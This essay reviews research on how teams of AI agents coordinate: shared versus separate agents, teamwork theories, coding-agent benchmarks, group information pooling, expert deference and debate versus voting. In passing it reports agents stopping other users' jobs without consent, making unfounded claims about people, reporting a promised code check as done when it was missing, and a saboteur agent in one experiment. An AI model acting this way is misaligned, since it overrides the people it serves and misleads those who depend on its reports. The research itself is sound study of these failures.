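Without messages, the separate agents reached only 7% in the computing setting. But at the clinic, agents using four of the five models did as well or better without messages as with them. They could still read shared patient notes, which may have made messages unnecessary.

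The causes of failure differed between settings. In one computing scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. Nadia needed her results for a Monday review, while Rosa's job could wait until Friday. The shared agent had all this information from the start, but each separate agent had only its own user's request. In larger teams, most agents never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

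GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so choosing agents by the group's score alone could favour those that interfere.

The clinic agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. Opus 5's agents tended to offer an urgent patient a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Among the personal assistants, the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent ordered without having read it. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent also made an unfounded claim about someone.

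Each setting needed its own remedy:

- **Computing:** Adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size.
- **Software release:** A lead agent, a stated order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change raised the result to 97%.
- **Clinic:** Instructions to insist on same-day appointments and act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%.
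- **Personal assistants:** The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of them, while simply running them again rescued 46%.

Some of these teams beat the shared agent, but the comparison favours them because their lead agents were told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the shared agent was told only to do its best for everyone. The shared agent at the clinic didn't get the extra instructions either.

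Conflicting interests only partly explain why separate agents did worse. When clinic patients gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents did almost as well as its shared agent (92.8% against 96.8%). When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents did much worse (56.9% against 92.6%). Much of the shared agent's advantage may therefore come from having all the information in one place.

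### Whether users should accept a shared agent

A higher total doesn't give every user a reason to accept a shared agent. In one of the release scenarios, the best plan includes three developers' changes and drops a fourth developer's. That developer might prefer an agent that argues for including their change, even if the group does worse.

A shared agent also depends on honest users. Rosa volunteered that her job could wait, and lost her place in the queue. If real users learned that the agent serves urgent requests first, many would start calling their requests urgent. The simulated users didn't do this, so a shared agent may work less well with real users than it did in the experiment.

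*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* lists private information, unequal authority and conflicting goals as problems for any agent that serves several people. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that agents controlled by large technology companies would increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave their platforms. They want people to control their own agents.

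A shared agent is easiest to justify for colleagues, because their employer can already set priorities and hear complaints. It is a poor choice for a buyer and a seller, who would each have to tell it the worst price they would accept.

Many cases fall in between, such as neighbours who share a car or companies that share a laboratory. They could keep separate agents and have the shared system enforce a few rules, such as requiring agents to read all messages before booking. Written instructions alone may not be enough. When Paliskara and colleagues told the personal assistants not to override one another, the results improved, but the assistants continued to do so.

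## Dividing the work and keeping to a shared plan

Cooperative agents can each do their own part correctly and still fail as a group. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One developer asks a coding agent to make a program ignore capitalization when it sorts a list, and another developer asks a second agent to add an option for descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line. Each version works, but keeping either one leaves out the change the other developer asked for.

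Researchers were studying this problem decades before language models could write code, and their answers still explain much of what goes wrong.

### Announcing tasks and bidding for them

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a way for the computers in a network to share out work without a central controller. It has four steps:

1. A computer with a task, the manager, announces it. The announcement describes the task briefly and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
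2. Each computer that qualifies ranks the announcements it has received. When it is free, it bids on the one that suits it best.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task.
4. The winner, the contractor, does the work. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts.

Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicles over a large area. Some computers, the managers, can process signals but have no sensors, so they announce that they need data. Computers with sensors bid to the nearest manager, because communication is easier over short distances. The manager then picks bidders that cover its area with a good mix of sensor types, so the match uses information from both sides.

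The contract net suits tasks that a manager can describe separately. In the sorting example, it would assign each request to an agent, but the agents could still overwrite each other's line.

### The duty to tell the others

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, asked what members of a team owe one another once they have started. Suppose A is driving ahead of B to show him the way home, and each intends to do his part for as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to keep leading and may speed off. If B recognises his street, he may pull over without telling A. Even if neither happens, B could mistake an unexpected turn for a sign that A has given up. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast such a convoy with ordinary traffic, where road signs coordinate the drivers but nobody is part of a team.

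Under their theory of joint intentions, two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe three things:

- They have not achieved the goal yet.
- They both want to achieve it.
- Each will keep it as at least a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

A belief is mutual if both agents hold it, both believe that the other holds it, and so on. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately learned that the goal is achieved or impossible and is trying to make this a mutual belief.

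When A is leading B in a convoy and realises that he is lost, he must give up leading, but he still has to tell B. B must also signal when he knows the way. He can't leave just because he suspects that A has given up, since the convoy would then break up at the first odd turn. B may waste some time following a driver who is lost, but he can rely on A to tell him.

The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief. When messages may not arrive, agents can't be certain they have reached it, because agent A doesn't know that agent B has received a message until B replies, and B doesn't know whether the reply arrived.

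### What a shared plan contains

Drivers in a convoy do much the same thing, but most teams divide a job into different parts. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, use the example of Kate and Dan, who are making dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Their SharedPlans theory requires a group to have:

- a mutual belief about the recipe, meaning the steps that make up the whole job
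- an intention, held by each member, that the group will do the job
- an intention, held by each member, that the others will succeed in their parts
- a plan for each part, made by whoever will do it

Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagne, but they must agree on the details of the dessert. Because Kate intends that Dan succeed, she can't take the only large pan when he needs it, even if her appetiser would turn out fine. She would have no such obligation if she and Dan had only separate plans.

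A plan can be incomplete when work begins. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe, and the two of them may later pay someone else to make the dessert.

The sorting agents had no shared recipe. They needed to agree on a single line of code that ignores capitalization and accepts a sort direction.

### The helicopters that waited

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, turned these theories into a working system. He had built simulated attack helicopters for military training, with a hand-written coordination plan for each situation. In demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, the teams kept breaking down in ways nobody had anticipated. Adding another plan after each breakdown did little to prevent the next one, so Tambe replaced the plans with STEAM, a set of 283 general teamwork rules based mainly on joint intentions.

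| What went wrong | What STEAM requires |
|---|---|
| One pilot processed its orders early and flew off alone | Nobody starts a team activity until the leader has announced it and every member has confirmed |
| The commander stopped fighting and flew home, leaving the others behind | A member who believes that an activity is achieved, impossible or irrelevant must tell the team before ending it |
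| The only scout crashed, and the others waited indefinitely for its report | The plan states which roles an activity depends on, so the others can infer that it has failed |

When a vital role is empty, the team looks for a member who has the right abilities and isn't indispensable elsewhere. The replacement announces the change and drops its old duties. If nobody can take over, the team returns home together. Messages include whatever information the next step requires, so a pilot who reports an enemy tank also gives its position.

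Telling everyone everything would be slow, and in a hostile area risky. A STEAM agent therefore sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C_mt is the cost of miscoordination and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 2. In clear weather there is a 5% chance that the others missed a waypoint, and the confusion would cost 10. The expected loss is 0.5, so the pilot stays silent. In fog the chance rises to 50% and the expected loss to 5, so the pilot reports the waypoint. An enemy tank is worth reporting even in clear weather, because an ambush might cost 1,000 and a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of 50. (STEAM itself used only the ratings low, medium and high.)

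A pilot may also be unsure whether the tank is a threat at all. If δ is the probability that the team really must stop what it is doing, and C_n is the cost of a false alarm, the condition becomes

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

When a false alarm would be expensive, the pilot sends a milder warning instead.

Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team under six conditions. The team that followed the rule completed its mission every time. A cautious team that always reported did too, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A reckless team that sent messages only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way to the battle, even under normal conditions. On a separate transport mission, the reckless team managed with one or two messages, but not when Tambe made some of the helicopters arrive late.

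STEAM addressed all nine breakdowns that Tambe lists, but he designed it with them in mind. Reuse is better evidence of how general the rules are. All 283 rules worked unchanged for the transport mission, but Tambe could reuse only 38% of them for simulated football, where players often failed to notice that a teammate had missed a pass.

### Fourteen ways for a team of language models to fail

STEAM's agents followed its rules because the rules were part of the program, whereas language models receive their obligations as written instructions, which they may misread or ignore.

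Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in seven popular systems for running teams of language models. Human experts read 150 traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did, and defined 14 types of failure. They agreed closely on the labels (0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model then labelled a larger set of 1,642 traces. The paper's percentages are shares of all the failures the model found, so they don't give the chance that a run will fail.

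| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Between agents | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
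| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Checking | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Doesn't check, or not completely | 8.2% |
| | Ends too early | 6.2% |

Most of these failures can also occur with a single agent, which may repeat steps, act against its own reasoning or skip a check. The two that most clearly involve a teammate, ignoring its input and withholding information, make up less than 3% of the total. Many of the failures come from the individual models and the instructions they receive, so the study doesn't show that teams fail mainly because their members coordinate badly.

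The exact percentages also depend on which model assigned the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, found that language models can assign different detailed causes to the same failure.

### Coding agents that share a codebase

To measure how well agents coordinate, researchers need tasks that each agent could do alone but that interfere with one another. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 such tasks for 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each received a different feature to add, worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

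Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both features. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success should fall somewhat if each added agent brings another feature that has to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, the 68.6% for pairs would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four, so the extra features would explain only part of the decline.

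Mediratta and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, which is still older than the Opus 5 in Anthropic's team tests. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has two kinds of task. In one, the requests conflict, so both agents need to change the same code, as in the sorting example. In the other, the agents write separate pieces that must fit together. These are the success rates for Opus 4.8:

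| How the agents worked | Conflicting requests | Pieces that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

The 16% is low partly because the researchers deliberately kept only conflicting tasks for which merging two correct solutions fails. The more useful result is that letting agents send messages helped little. A stricter version, which required agents to announce each change and agree on it before continuing, reached at most 32% and 77%. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding software showed much the same pattern.

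Success rose sharply when each agent also saw the other's request and was told to solve both together. However, on conflicting requests this used 2.74 times as many tokens as one agent, while taking turns used 1.18 times as many. Mediratta and colleagues object to taking turns because hundreds of agents can't all wait for one another. But an agent would have to wait only for those that edit the same code, if it can find out which ones they are.

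### Which obligations the agents broke

Agents that choose their own tasks often duplicate work. The contract net prevents this by awarding each task to one agent. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) tested a modern equivalent, in which coding agents share a task list and temporarily lease a task before starting it. The share of completed work that duplicated a teammate's fell from 78% to zero, and the number of different tasks finished per round more than tripled.

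Bidding also depends on agents finding one another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends Cemri and colleagues' list of failure types to agents that work for different people, and adds "undiscovered capability" to the list.

Agents also need the agreed recipe that SharedPlans requires, because leases don't ensure that the finished pieces fit together. In CooperBench, agents often agreed on only part of that recipe. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, but messages did not significantly raise overall success. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which values their code should use.

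ParallACT shows the same gap. In 53% of failures where the pieces had to fit together, the code merged without conflict, but the two halves disagreed on a name, a function's inputs or the format of the data. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) also found changes that merged cleanly but then failed hidden tests.

Joint intentions require more than sending a message, because the other agent has to read and believe it. The Opus 4.8 agents in ParallACT usually wrote about the right piece of code, but about a third of their messages went unread. Recipients read less than a quarter of them before making their first edit. CooperBench put every message straight into the recipient's next prompt, and this wasn't enough either. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and assigned each a main cause:

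- In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. One agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported it as finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down, for example because a direct question got no answer.

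SharedPlans also requires members to intend that the others succeed. When Opus 4.8 agents took turns in ParallACT, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 15% of handoffs if it saw only the current code, but in 30% if it could also see who had changed what. The records suggest that the second agent mistook the first one's edits for failed attempts at its own task. An edit history is therefore safer if it also includes the purpose of each change.

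Some jobs had no owner. Two agents could agree on a correct design and then each leave the merging to the other. STEAM checks for this kind of empty role. When the agents knew both requests, they named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of the conflicting tasks. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the other runs. The 29% comes from only about seven runs, and owners may have been easier to name on easier tasks, so this is weak evidence that naming an owner caused the higher success rate.

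### A worked assignment

Suppose Ana wants the address book in her company's app to ignore capitals when it sorts names, and Ben wants a button that reverses the order. Each has a coding agent. Before either agent edits anything, both confirm this assignment:

| | Sorting function | Button | Merged program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Ana's agent |
| **Inputs** | Both requests and the current code | Both requests and the agreed interface | Both finished parts |
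| **Interface** | `sort_names(names, descending=False)` returns a new list | Calls `sort_names` but never edits it | Stays as agreed |
| **Completion test** | bob, Ana, carla becomes Ana, bob, carla, or the reverse if `descending` is true | Each press switches between the two orders | Both tests pass on the merged code |
| **Whom to tell if the plan breaks** | Ben's agent | Ana's agent | Ben's agent, then Ana and Ben |

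Ben's agent can build the button with a stand-in that returns two fixed lists, then replace the stand-in when the real function is ready.

The interface still doesn't specify whether "ana" or "Ana" comes first in descending order when the list contains both. Python's option for descending order keeps such names in their original order, while sorting normally and then reversing the list reverses that order. Both versions pass the tests in the table, so the agents should choose one and add a test for it.

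STEAM's rule helps agents decide what else is worth a message. If Ana's agent renames a variable inside the function, nothing changes for Ben's agent, so a message would waste tokens. If Ana's agent renames `descending`, the button will stop working and Ben's agent will have no way of knowing why, so Ana's agent should ask before making the change.

Now suppose Ana's agent discovers that the app loads only 50 names at a time. The function would sort each batch correctly and pass its test, but the whole address book would be in the wrong order. Ana's agent must say so immediately, even though its own part works. Ben's agent confirms reading the message and stops work on the button. The two then agree on a new interface in which the database sorts the names before the app loads them.

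## Getting a group to use what its members know

Ana's agent could tell that its discovery about the address book mattered to its partner. But a fact often looks unimportant until someone combines it with a fact another member has. A group can also hear the right answer from its best member and choose a different answer. In both cases, the effort of choosing good members is wasted.

### Facts that only one member has

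In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task to study how groups pool information. The facts that all members share favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and the group can identify the right option only by combining them.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of evidence for guilt, and each also knows a different piece of evidence for innocence. Each person has more evidence for guilt than for innocence, so all three would vote guilty. If they first shared everything they knew, they would have three pieces of evidence for innocence and two for guilt.

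The facts can also be harder to connect. In a task from Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, four agents choose a destination in an emergency. They all know that West City (across a bridge) and East Town (through a tunnel) are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

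- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together mean that the bridge will probably flood. Those about the truck and the fire mean that the tunnel is probably impassable. North Hill is the right answer because it also has a driveway. No single private fact rules out either of the other destinations.

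Groups of people do badly at tasks where the relevant facts are split among members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, in which such groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact. A common explanation is that groups spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows.

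Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, found a simpler cause, which is that members forget information. They paid groups of four students to pick the best of three political candidates. When the students could bring their information sheets to the discussion, all 12 groups chose correctly. When they had to rely on memory, only 2 of 18 did. In a second experiment with fewer facts, students remembered 85% of them correctly, which should have been enough for groups to succeed 78% of the time, but only 35% did.

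Most of the shortfall came from memory errors. If Ana misremembers a shared fact, her teammates can correct her, but nobody can correct her about a fact that only she knew. The shared facts favour the wrong candidate, so these corrections help that candidate.

Disagreement helps a group use what its members know. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with 135 groups of three. Groups hardly ever chose the right option if all their members first preferred the same wrong one. Groups whose members started with different preferences did significantly better, even when none of those preferences was right, mainly because they discussed the options more intensely.

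### Language models with the facts in front of them

A language model doesn't have to remember its private facts, because they stay in its context. Yet when Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks, the agents were right only 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. All 15 are older than the leading models of late 2026.

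To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, the researchers changed how they communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a "secretary" who summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts added to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

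So the agents could use the facts once they had them, but rarely mentioned them. Asking agents to share was less effective than requiring them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored only 46.7% when their prompt told them to share all their information.

Full disclosure works when each agent has a few facts, but an agent that has read a whole code base can't paste all of it into a message. Exchanging facts over two rounds is more practical. In each round, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and a reason the current favourite might be wrong. Then each agent summarises the strongest evidence and remaining doubts before voting. This may work less well when an agent has hundreds of facts and has to guess which ones matter.

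Adding a devil's advocate is riskier. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to be adversarial raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. The dissenters in the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues actually preferred another option, whereas these agents had been told to disagree.

In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a program runs the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The program then asks one agent to challenge the favourite option, explain a disagreement or contribute a new fact. For a challenge or an explanation, it chooses the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and for a new fact, it chooses the agent that has spoken least.

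Across 12 models, this method produced more accurate decisions than fixed or unstructured discussion. Its statistical guarantee covers only how each step scores on a formula for a good discussion, not whether the final answer is right. The program also has to simulate the alternatives to each step, so even a short discussion can use a lot of computation.

### When the best member speaks and the group doesn't follow

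In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues studied teams of four models that differed in skill. The models first answered a question separately, then presented their answers in random order and discussed them for four rounds. Each model then answered again, and the majority answer became the team's.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and a different mix of models for each:

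| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best single model | Team told who the expert was | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU Pro) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
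| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues calculated the relative synergy gap, which is how far a team falls short of its best member's score, as a share of that score. They chose the best member separately for each question, so a team could close the gap only by always trusting whichever member was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best-member score was 47.5 and the team scored 28, a gap of 41.1%. The gap was smallest on MMLU Pro, at 6.3%.

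This standard is demanding, since no single model scored 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and some of the right answers on multiple-choice tests are lucky guesses. The team's shortfall on that benchmark is only (29 − 28)/29, or 3.4%, when measured against the best single model, GPT-5. On four of the five benchmarks, the team was between half a point and two points behind the best single model, and with 100 questions, gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

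The exception was mathematics, where the team was 10.5 points behind. Its best member was GPT-4o mini, and two of the others scored below 40% alone. All five teams beat their average member (weak synergy), but none showed strong synergy unless the researchers told it which member was the expert. A buyer who knew which model was best could have used it alone and avoided paying for the other three.

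### Finding the expert and following the expert

A team may fail to identify its expert, or identify the expert and still not follow them. To separate these two failures, Pappu and colleagues told some teams which member was the expert on each question. The improvement measures the failure to identify the expert, and the remaining shortfall measures the failure to follow them. On SimpleQA, naming the expert raised the score from 51% to 60% and left a shortfall of 2.3 points.

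Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is following the expert, but their benchmark results are mixed. Failure to identify the expert accounts for more of the gap on SimpleQA, graduate science and mathematics, while failure to follow the expert accounts for more on the other two benchmarks. The hints were also better than any real team could get, because the researchers used the answer key to pick the expert. On SimpleQA, they also told the agents in the prompt that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

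The conclusion has better support from an exercise that psychologists use with people. The team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their value for survival. One agent received NASA's reasoning about the items. The error is the total number of places by which the items are out of position:

| Who ranked the items | Average error |
|---|---|
| The expert alone | 15.0 |
| Four agents, all with NASA's reasoning | 16.2 |
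| One expert and three others, expert not named | 25.1 |
| One expert and three others, expert named | 25.4 |

Telling the group who the expert was made no difference here. Discussion itself did little harm, since four experts together did almost as well as one alone. Performance dropped when the expert had to persuade teammates who knew less.

The transcripts suggest this was partly because the agents compromised instead of deferring to the expert. In one, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent praised both sides' arguments and proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse relative to their expert (r = 0.55), while teams that deferred more to the expert did better. These are only correlations, and the agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku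 and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024.

Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. The researchers used a program to search for a better prompt for the Moon exercise, and it produced an instruction to copy the expert's ranking exactly. This reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still higher than the expert's own 13.6. There is also little reason to use a team that only copies its expert.

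Pappu and colleagues contrast these agents with human teams, which reliably match an expert once they know who the expert is. But *Making better decisions in groups* describes an "equality bias" in people, a tendency in small groups to give everyone's opinion the same weight. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that when two people of very different ability discussed what they had seen, the pair did worse than its better member. This didn't happen when they expressed their confidence through a non-verbal system the experimenters supplied.

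### Why compromise limits a saboteur

The same habit can protect a team. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, the teams' results barely got worse.

When a group of four averages its members' rankings, each member has a quarter of the influence, whether expert or saboteur. This limits the harm a saboteur can do, but it also limits how much an expert can help. Suppose an item belongs in 3rd place, three ordinary agents put it in 5th, and a saboteur puts it in 15th. The average is 7.5, which is 4.5 places too low, compared with 12 if everyone followed the saboteur. If the fourth member is instead an expert who puts the item in 3rd, the average is 4.5, so the error falls only from the ordinary agents' 2 places to 1.5.

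The experiment doesn't prove that compromise protected the teams, because the final majority vote also limited the saboteur, who had only one vote in four. Each condition was run only three times. No team included an expert, so the experiment didn't test whether a team can resist a saboteur while following an expert. If a team were told to defer to one member, naming the wrong member would be more dangerous.

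### What debate adds to a vote

Debate takes much more computation than a vote, because every agent reads the others' answers and responds, often several times. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured what this adds. They used five copies of a small model and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate:

| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
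|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, best type of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains people credit to debate. They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent's belief is like an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It hears from an identical agent and adds a ball for whatever answer it hears. With a 60% chance, the share of right balls rises to 4/6, and with a 40% chance it falls to 3/6. The expected share is

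0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. Individual debates can go well or badly, but on average the agents learn nothing from one another.

In the model, agents count answers and ignore arguments. Debate can do better if right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones, and the results don't rule this out. Voting's lead with Qwen comes entirely from two sets of mathematics problems. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of open debate matched voting or beat it by up to 2.7 points.

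Debate would help much more if agents never abandoned a right answer. Using the answer key to make agents keep right answers raised Qwen's accuracy above 82%. Having agents keep any answer that matched the majority, which doesn't require the key, raised the accuracy of two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below a plain vote.

The agents in these experiments were copies of one model, so none of them had more knowledge than the others. In the teams that Pappu and colleagues tested, discussion beat a plain vote on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as each of its three teammates. They could easily outvote it, but discussion gave it a chance to change their answers.

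### Judges and syntheses

Voting on answers is hard when the task is to write a report, because no two reports are the same. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared three ways to get a single answer from several, using 42 open-ended tasks that ranged from debugging to ethics. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. Then a panel of other models picked the best one, the three models that wrote the answers voted for the best one, or Claude Sonnet blended the three answers into a new one.

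The researchers compared each result with an answer from Opus alone. In this table, 0.5 means that the two were equally good:

| Method | Scored by the original panel | Scored by independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Panel picks one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Authors vote for one answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Sonnet blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The 0.810 figure is inflated because the same panel picked the answers and scored them. The 0.611 comes from two independent judges, after the researchers set aside a third that called almost every comparison a tie. The three methods ranked in the same order under both sets of judges. The researchers didn't compare the results with GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone, so the experiment can't show strong synergy.

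Blending can dilute an excellent answer with two mediocre ones. But Sonnet, which wrote the blended answer, is also a smaller model than Opus, and that may explain some of the loss. In *You're Hired*, however, a program that first ranked the answers and then fused only the best ones beat the best single model on school mathematics.

A judge is worth having only if it is good enough. Maryanskyy and colleagues measure its quality, s, on a scale from 0 for a random pick to 1 for always picking the best answer. A mixed team beats its best member if s exceeds

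s\* = (B − M)/(O − M)

where B is the best member's score, M is the members' average and O is the score with a perfect judge. For the graduate science questions in the experiment by Pappu and colleagues, M is 67.3, B is 78 and O is 88.8, so s\* is about 0.5. By this measure, the plain vote had a quality of about 0.27 and the discussion about 0.4. Only naming the expert, at about 0.73, was good enough. A manager can calculate s\* from the members' past results before paying for a judge.

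### Matching the rule to the task

*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that talking until everyone agrees works best on questions of knowledge, while voting works best on questions of reasoning. This fits the results for Qwen, where voting did better than debate only in mathematics. Arithmetic slips often differ between attempts, so a vote can remove them. If an agent doesn't know a fact, asking it again rarely helps, but a teammate may know it.

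In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, and voting with models of about 8 billion. The smaller models often adopted the first or most popular argument even when it was wrong. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) found that voting was better overall on questions about a passage of text, but consensus was better when the passage didn't contain the answer. Requiring agreement probably makes it harder for one agent's invented answer to be accepted.

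| Task | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on facts that members hold separately | Collect the facts, then decide | Members leave out a fact that seems unimportant |
| Short answers from members of similar ability | Vote on separate answers | Members share the same mistake |
| One member is known to be much better at this kind of question | Defer to that member, or use it alone | The group trusts the wrong member |
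| Long answers of varying quality | A judge picks one | The judge prefers a style to a better answer |
| Parts that cover different ground, such as chapters | Synthesis | The parts contradict one another |
| A wrong answer is worse than no answer | Consensus | Members agree too easily |

If the members differ in ability but nobody stands out on every question, a vote can give more weight to confident members. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which this did slightly better than a plain vote, but only after the researchers corrected the models' stated confidence. If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, they should be weighted as 60% confident.

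The rules also work in sequence. The three people judging the suspect could write down all their evidence, read one another's lists, and then vote in secret. The lists would bring out the private facts, and the secret vote would stop the first speaker from swaying the others.

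## Working with unfamiliar teammates

Unlike the people judging the suspect, strangers often have no chance to agree on a procedure before they start. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of several people in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They should call an ambulance, check the cyclist's breathing and look for a doctor, but they don't know who among them has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language.

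Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that could work well with teammates that its designers had not built and that it had not trained with. This is the problem of ad hoc teamwork. Rescue robots from different manufacturers would face it after an earthquake, and so would a company's AI agent that joins a project with other companies' agents.

### Scoring one member in many teams

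An agent's value as a teammate depends on the team, so Stone and colleagues proposed comparing two agents, X and Y, in the same place in many teams:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team at random from those that are good enough to do the task.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put X in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with Y.
5. Repeat this many times and add up each agent's scores.

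The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate, but only for that kind of task and that pool of teammates. The method resembles the repeated random assignment that Weidmann and Deming used with people. The comparison is cleaner with software agents because X and Y can join exactly the same team for the same task, whereas people would remember the first attempt.

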